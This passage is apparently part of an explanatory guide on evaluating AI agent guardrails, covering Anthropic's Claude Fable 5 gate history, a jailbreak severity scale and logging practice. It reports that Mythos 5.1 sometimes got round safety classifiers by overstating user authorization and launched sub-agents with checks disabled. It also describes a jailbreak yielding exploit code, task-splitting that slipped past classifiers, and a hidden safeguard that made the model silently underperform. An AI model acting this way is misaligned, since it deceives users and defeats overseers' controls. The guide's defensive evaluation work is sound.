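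In the paired rerun of 389 episodes, five attacks succeeded only with the stricter gate on, and 34 succeeded only with it off. For the lighter gate, the figures were 22 and 29, so its small net benefit hides many attacks that succeeded only with it on.

Some attacks succeeded only with the gate on. Ray attributes them to agents changing course after a block, but some may be due to chance. In the main test's 140 travel episodes, the lighter gate blocked nothing, yet successful attacks rose from 8 to 9 and completed tasks fell from 15 to 13. An operator can measure this random variation by running the agent twice without the gate before comparing either run with a gated one.

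More capable agents can also work around gates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases inside the company in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases, and a few in which it started sub-agents with permission checks switched off, made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

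A shadow deployment never blocks anything, so it can't reveal how customers react to being blocked. After a shadow period, the pharmacy could switch on a new version of its gate for a randomly chosen tenth of customers and keep the old version for the rest. It should then compare whole conversations, including repeated requests and calls to the shop, because a refusal affects later messages. To compare the gate with no gate at all, it would have to use invented customers, so that no real health data leaks.

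### Claude Fable 5 from June to September 2026

The gate around Claude Fable 5 has the best-documented operating history of any in public use. Anthropic changed it several times within three months:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| June 10 | Anthropic promises to make a hidden safeguard visible | Notice of each fallback in AI development |
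| June 12 | The US government imposes export controls | Nobody can use the model |
| July 1 | The model returns with a retrained security classifier | More false flags in routine coding |
| August 7 | Anthropic retrains the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 replaces Fable 5 as the latest version | Fewer false flags than at the June launch |

Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% was an average over sessions, and the rate varied widely between users. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model, so a biologist might have met the fallback in nearly every session, while many other users never saw it.

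The export controls followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic later reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration code.

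Before launch, outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. The Amazon technique was much narrower and, by Anthropic's account, reached only into the safety margin of probably harmless requests. The model still went offline for almost three weeks because of it, so a test for universal jailbreaks doesn't show how likely a serious incident is.

The retrained classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks variations on it. Anthropic's announcement doesn't quantify the increase in false flags on routine coding.

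The August update instead let more harmless requests through. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still flagged harmful requests and research with both good and bad uses. Questions about lab results or symptoms now usually reach Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model.

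An 85% drop in fallbacks can mean that the classifier makes fewer mistakes, the policy allows more, or the classifier now misses more dangerous requests. The announcement gives no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell which explanations apply. An operator who rewrites a policy should keep a fixed set of examples, label it under the old and new rules, and report how both classifier versions perform against each set of labels.

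Anthropic changed its computer security policy with Fable 5.1, which may now look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often work from. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model is more capable, and Fable 5.1's classifiers still trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's.

Trajectory Labs, an outside company that tests AI safeguards, quickly probed the limits of the new policy. It sent Fable 5.1 over 6,500 requests during about 74 hours of testing and reported 11 possible breaks. In 10 of them, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that the policy allows. Four of those 10 sessions led to a working exploit, each time with help from a weaker model. A more accurate classifier wouldn't have stopped these sessions, because each request complied with the policy.

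### The dispute over hidden safeguards

Fable 5 originally had a safeguard that would limit Claude's effectiveness, without telling the user, on requests aimed at developing frontier AI models, such as designing specialized chips. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes this policy from the first version of the model's system card, Anthropic's safety document. The methods quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* included altering the prompt and using steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune.

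Critics objected within a day. Understanding AI reported that they feared academic researchers could no longer benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert said that a model that makes itself less intelligent without telling the user is "categorically misaligned".

Anthropic reversed the decision on June 10 and apologized. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company concluded that this was the wrong tradeoff. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the change to a fallback like the others.

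Someone who sees every block can probe the gate by changing a request until one version passes. Anthropic's automated attacker works this way. It gets up to 400 calls, finds out when the safeguards have blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.

But hiding the decision from attackers also hides it from honest users. Suppose the pharmacy's gate responded to a flag by making the answer vaguer. Anna would read "Your order may be ready soon" and have no reason to suspect that a classifier had misjudged her question. She wouldn't know to complain, so the pharmacy would lose one of its main sources of evidence about false flags. The pharmacy can instead tell her that the gate withheld something and which rule it applied, while keeping the score and threshold secret. This gives an attacker some help, though less than revealing the score would.

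Making the safeguard visible didn't settle whether it should exist. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued instead that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI development, while everyone else should have access. Anthropic kept the restriction because it worries about speeding up developers who may lack comparable safeguards. It also cited national security, giving the example of foreign adversaries using Claude to optimize their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). If Anthropic was right that hidden safeguards can be narrower, the visible version probably flags more harmless requests than the hidden one would have.

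### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The Amazon report showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
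|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

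The sum gives a level: none (CJS-0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Each level is several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example when the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, but they can't lower it.

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

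This moving baseline is also the scale's most debatable feature. If five companies release models with equally serious weaknesses, each can point to the other four and score its own jailbreak at zero, even though attackers now have five tools instead of none. In Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique let the model do nothing that eight other models couldn't, which would put it at CJS-0. Yet the US government had found the report serious enough to restrict the model. A shared scale can settle such a disagreement only if both sides trust whoever assigns the scores, and a developer has an interest in low scores.

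Operators need to rescore old findings, because a jailbreak known only to a trusted reporter scores zero for discoverability, and that score is out of date as soon as someone leaks the method. Anthropic concedes that any scoring method will be imperfect. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that questions remained about how to assess future jailbreaks.

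Readers should also check which levels a claim covers. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but it could still know of jailbreaks at the three lower levels.

The pharmacy would have to replace capability gain with the harm of a disclosure, since nobody needs expert skills to misuse Daniel's diagnosis. It can keep the other criteria, measuring breadth by the number of customers a technique can expose. If a widely shared prompt reveals anyone's medicines on the first try, the pharmacy should switch the assistant off that night. If a technique takes 40 rephrasings and works on only one record, the assistant can probably stay online while staff fix the problem. Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock for urgent reports, and the pharmacy needs at least a phone number that someone answers.

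### Logs and appeals

To investigate any of these incidents, an operator has to be able to reconstruct what the gate did. For each draft, the pharmacy's log should contain:

- the conversation, reply and draft numbers, and the path the reply took to the customer
- the score, threshold and verdict, or the timeout
- the gate's state before and after, and its decision
- the versions of the model, classifier, policy and gate software
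- what the customer did next, such as rephrasing the request or leaving

The log will also contain withheld drafts about people like Daniel, so it needs its own protection. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests and to reduce false positives. It logs every time a person reads the data, which it then deletes in almost all cases when the 30 days are up. The pharmacy could likewise log access and delete the text after a month, but keep the scores and decisions.

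Appeals reveal only one kind of error. Suppose the classifier falsely flags 198 of 10,000 replies, 50 of those flags end in a refusal, and one in five of the refused customers complains. The pharmacy receives 10 complaints about false blocks. It probably receives none about the 10 leaks the classifier missed, because Daniel doesn't know that Anna has read about his insulin. Retraining the classifier only on successful appeals would make it pass more replies without giving it any examples of the leaks it missed.

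Staff therefore have to search the released replies for leaks, and they can start with those that scored just below the threshold. In the pharmacy's sample, 402 replies scored between 0.3 and 0.5, and these included six of the 10 missed leaks. The other four were among 9,310 replies with lower scores, where staff can only check a random sample. Without that sample, they would never find leaks that the classifier scores as completely harmless.

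A pharmacist should also judge each appeal before the example enters the training data, since someone trying to get Daniel's records can appeal too. Finally, staff should set some examples aside for calibration. A classifier tends to score the examples it was trained on more accurately than new ones, so a threshold based on them would miss more leaks than promised.

### What to rerun after a change

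| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Main model | Miss and false-block rates on new drafts, calibration, coverage, red-team attacks, paired runs |
| Classifier | Both error rates in each language, calibration, known and new attacks, timeouts, paired runs |
| Threshold | Both error rates from stored scores, known attacks, paired runs |
| Policy | Relabeling of the test examples, then all the classifier tests |
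| Gate's table or software | Model checking, transition tests, coverage |
| Supplier's service or operating system | Coverage, timeouts |

Even a threshold change, which looks like the easiest kind, needs paired runs. The pharmacy can recalculate both error rates from its log in minutes, but it can't tell from the log how customers will react to the extra refusals.

The tests change over time, which can make a new version look better or worse than it is. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks from its automated attack test, added seven, and upgraded the model that grades the results. It then ran the new test on Fable 5 and two other earlier models, with eight runs for each. On this test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Comparing its results with the scores published in June would have mixed changes in the safeguards with changes in the test.

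### Four things to report

Ray proposes a minimum standard for anyone who publishes an evaluation of a guardrail. These are its four items, with the answers the pharmacy could give:

| Item | Pharmacy's answer |
|---|---|
| The policy language, the questions that need a judgment, and the data the gate trusts | An exact rule compares customer numbers. A classifier judges whether a reply reveals health data. The gate trusts the identity check and the customer database. |
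| The target miss and false-block rates, not just AUC | At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses 10% of leaks and flags 2% of harmless replies. |
| Whether the agent can see that the gate blocked it, with paired runs that could reveal changed behavior | The rewriting model learns which rule a draft broke, and customers see refusals. The pharmacy has not yet done paired runs. |
| The examples behind any guarantee, the assumption that future cases resemble them, and the margin for attacks | The rates come from 100 leaks in ordinary conversations. They include no margin for attackers, so they guarantee nothing against them. |

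The last two answers are unflattering, but they tell a buyer or regulator which tests to ask for next.
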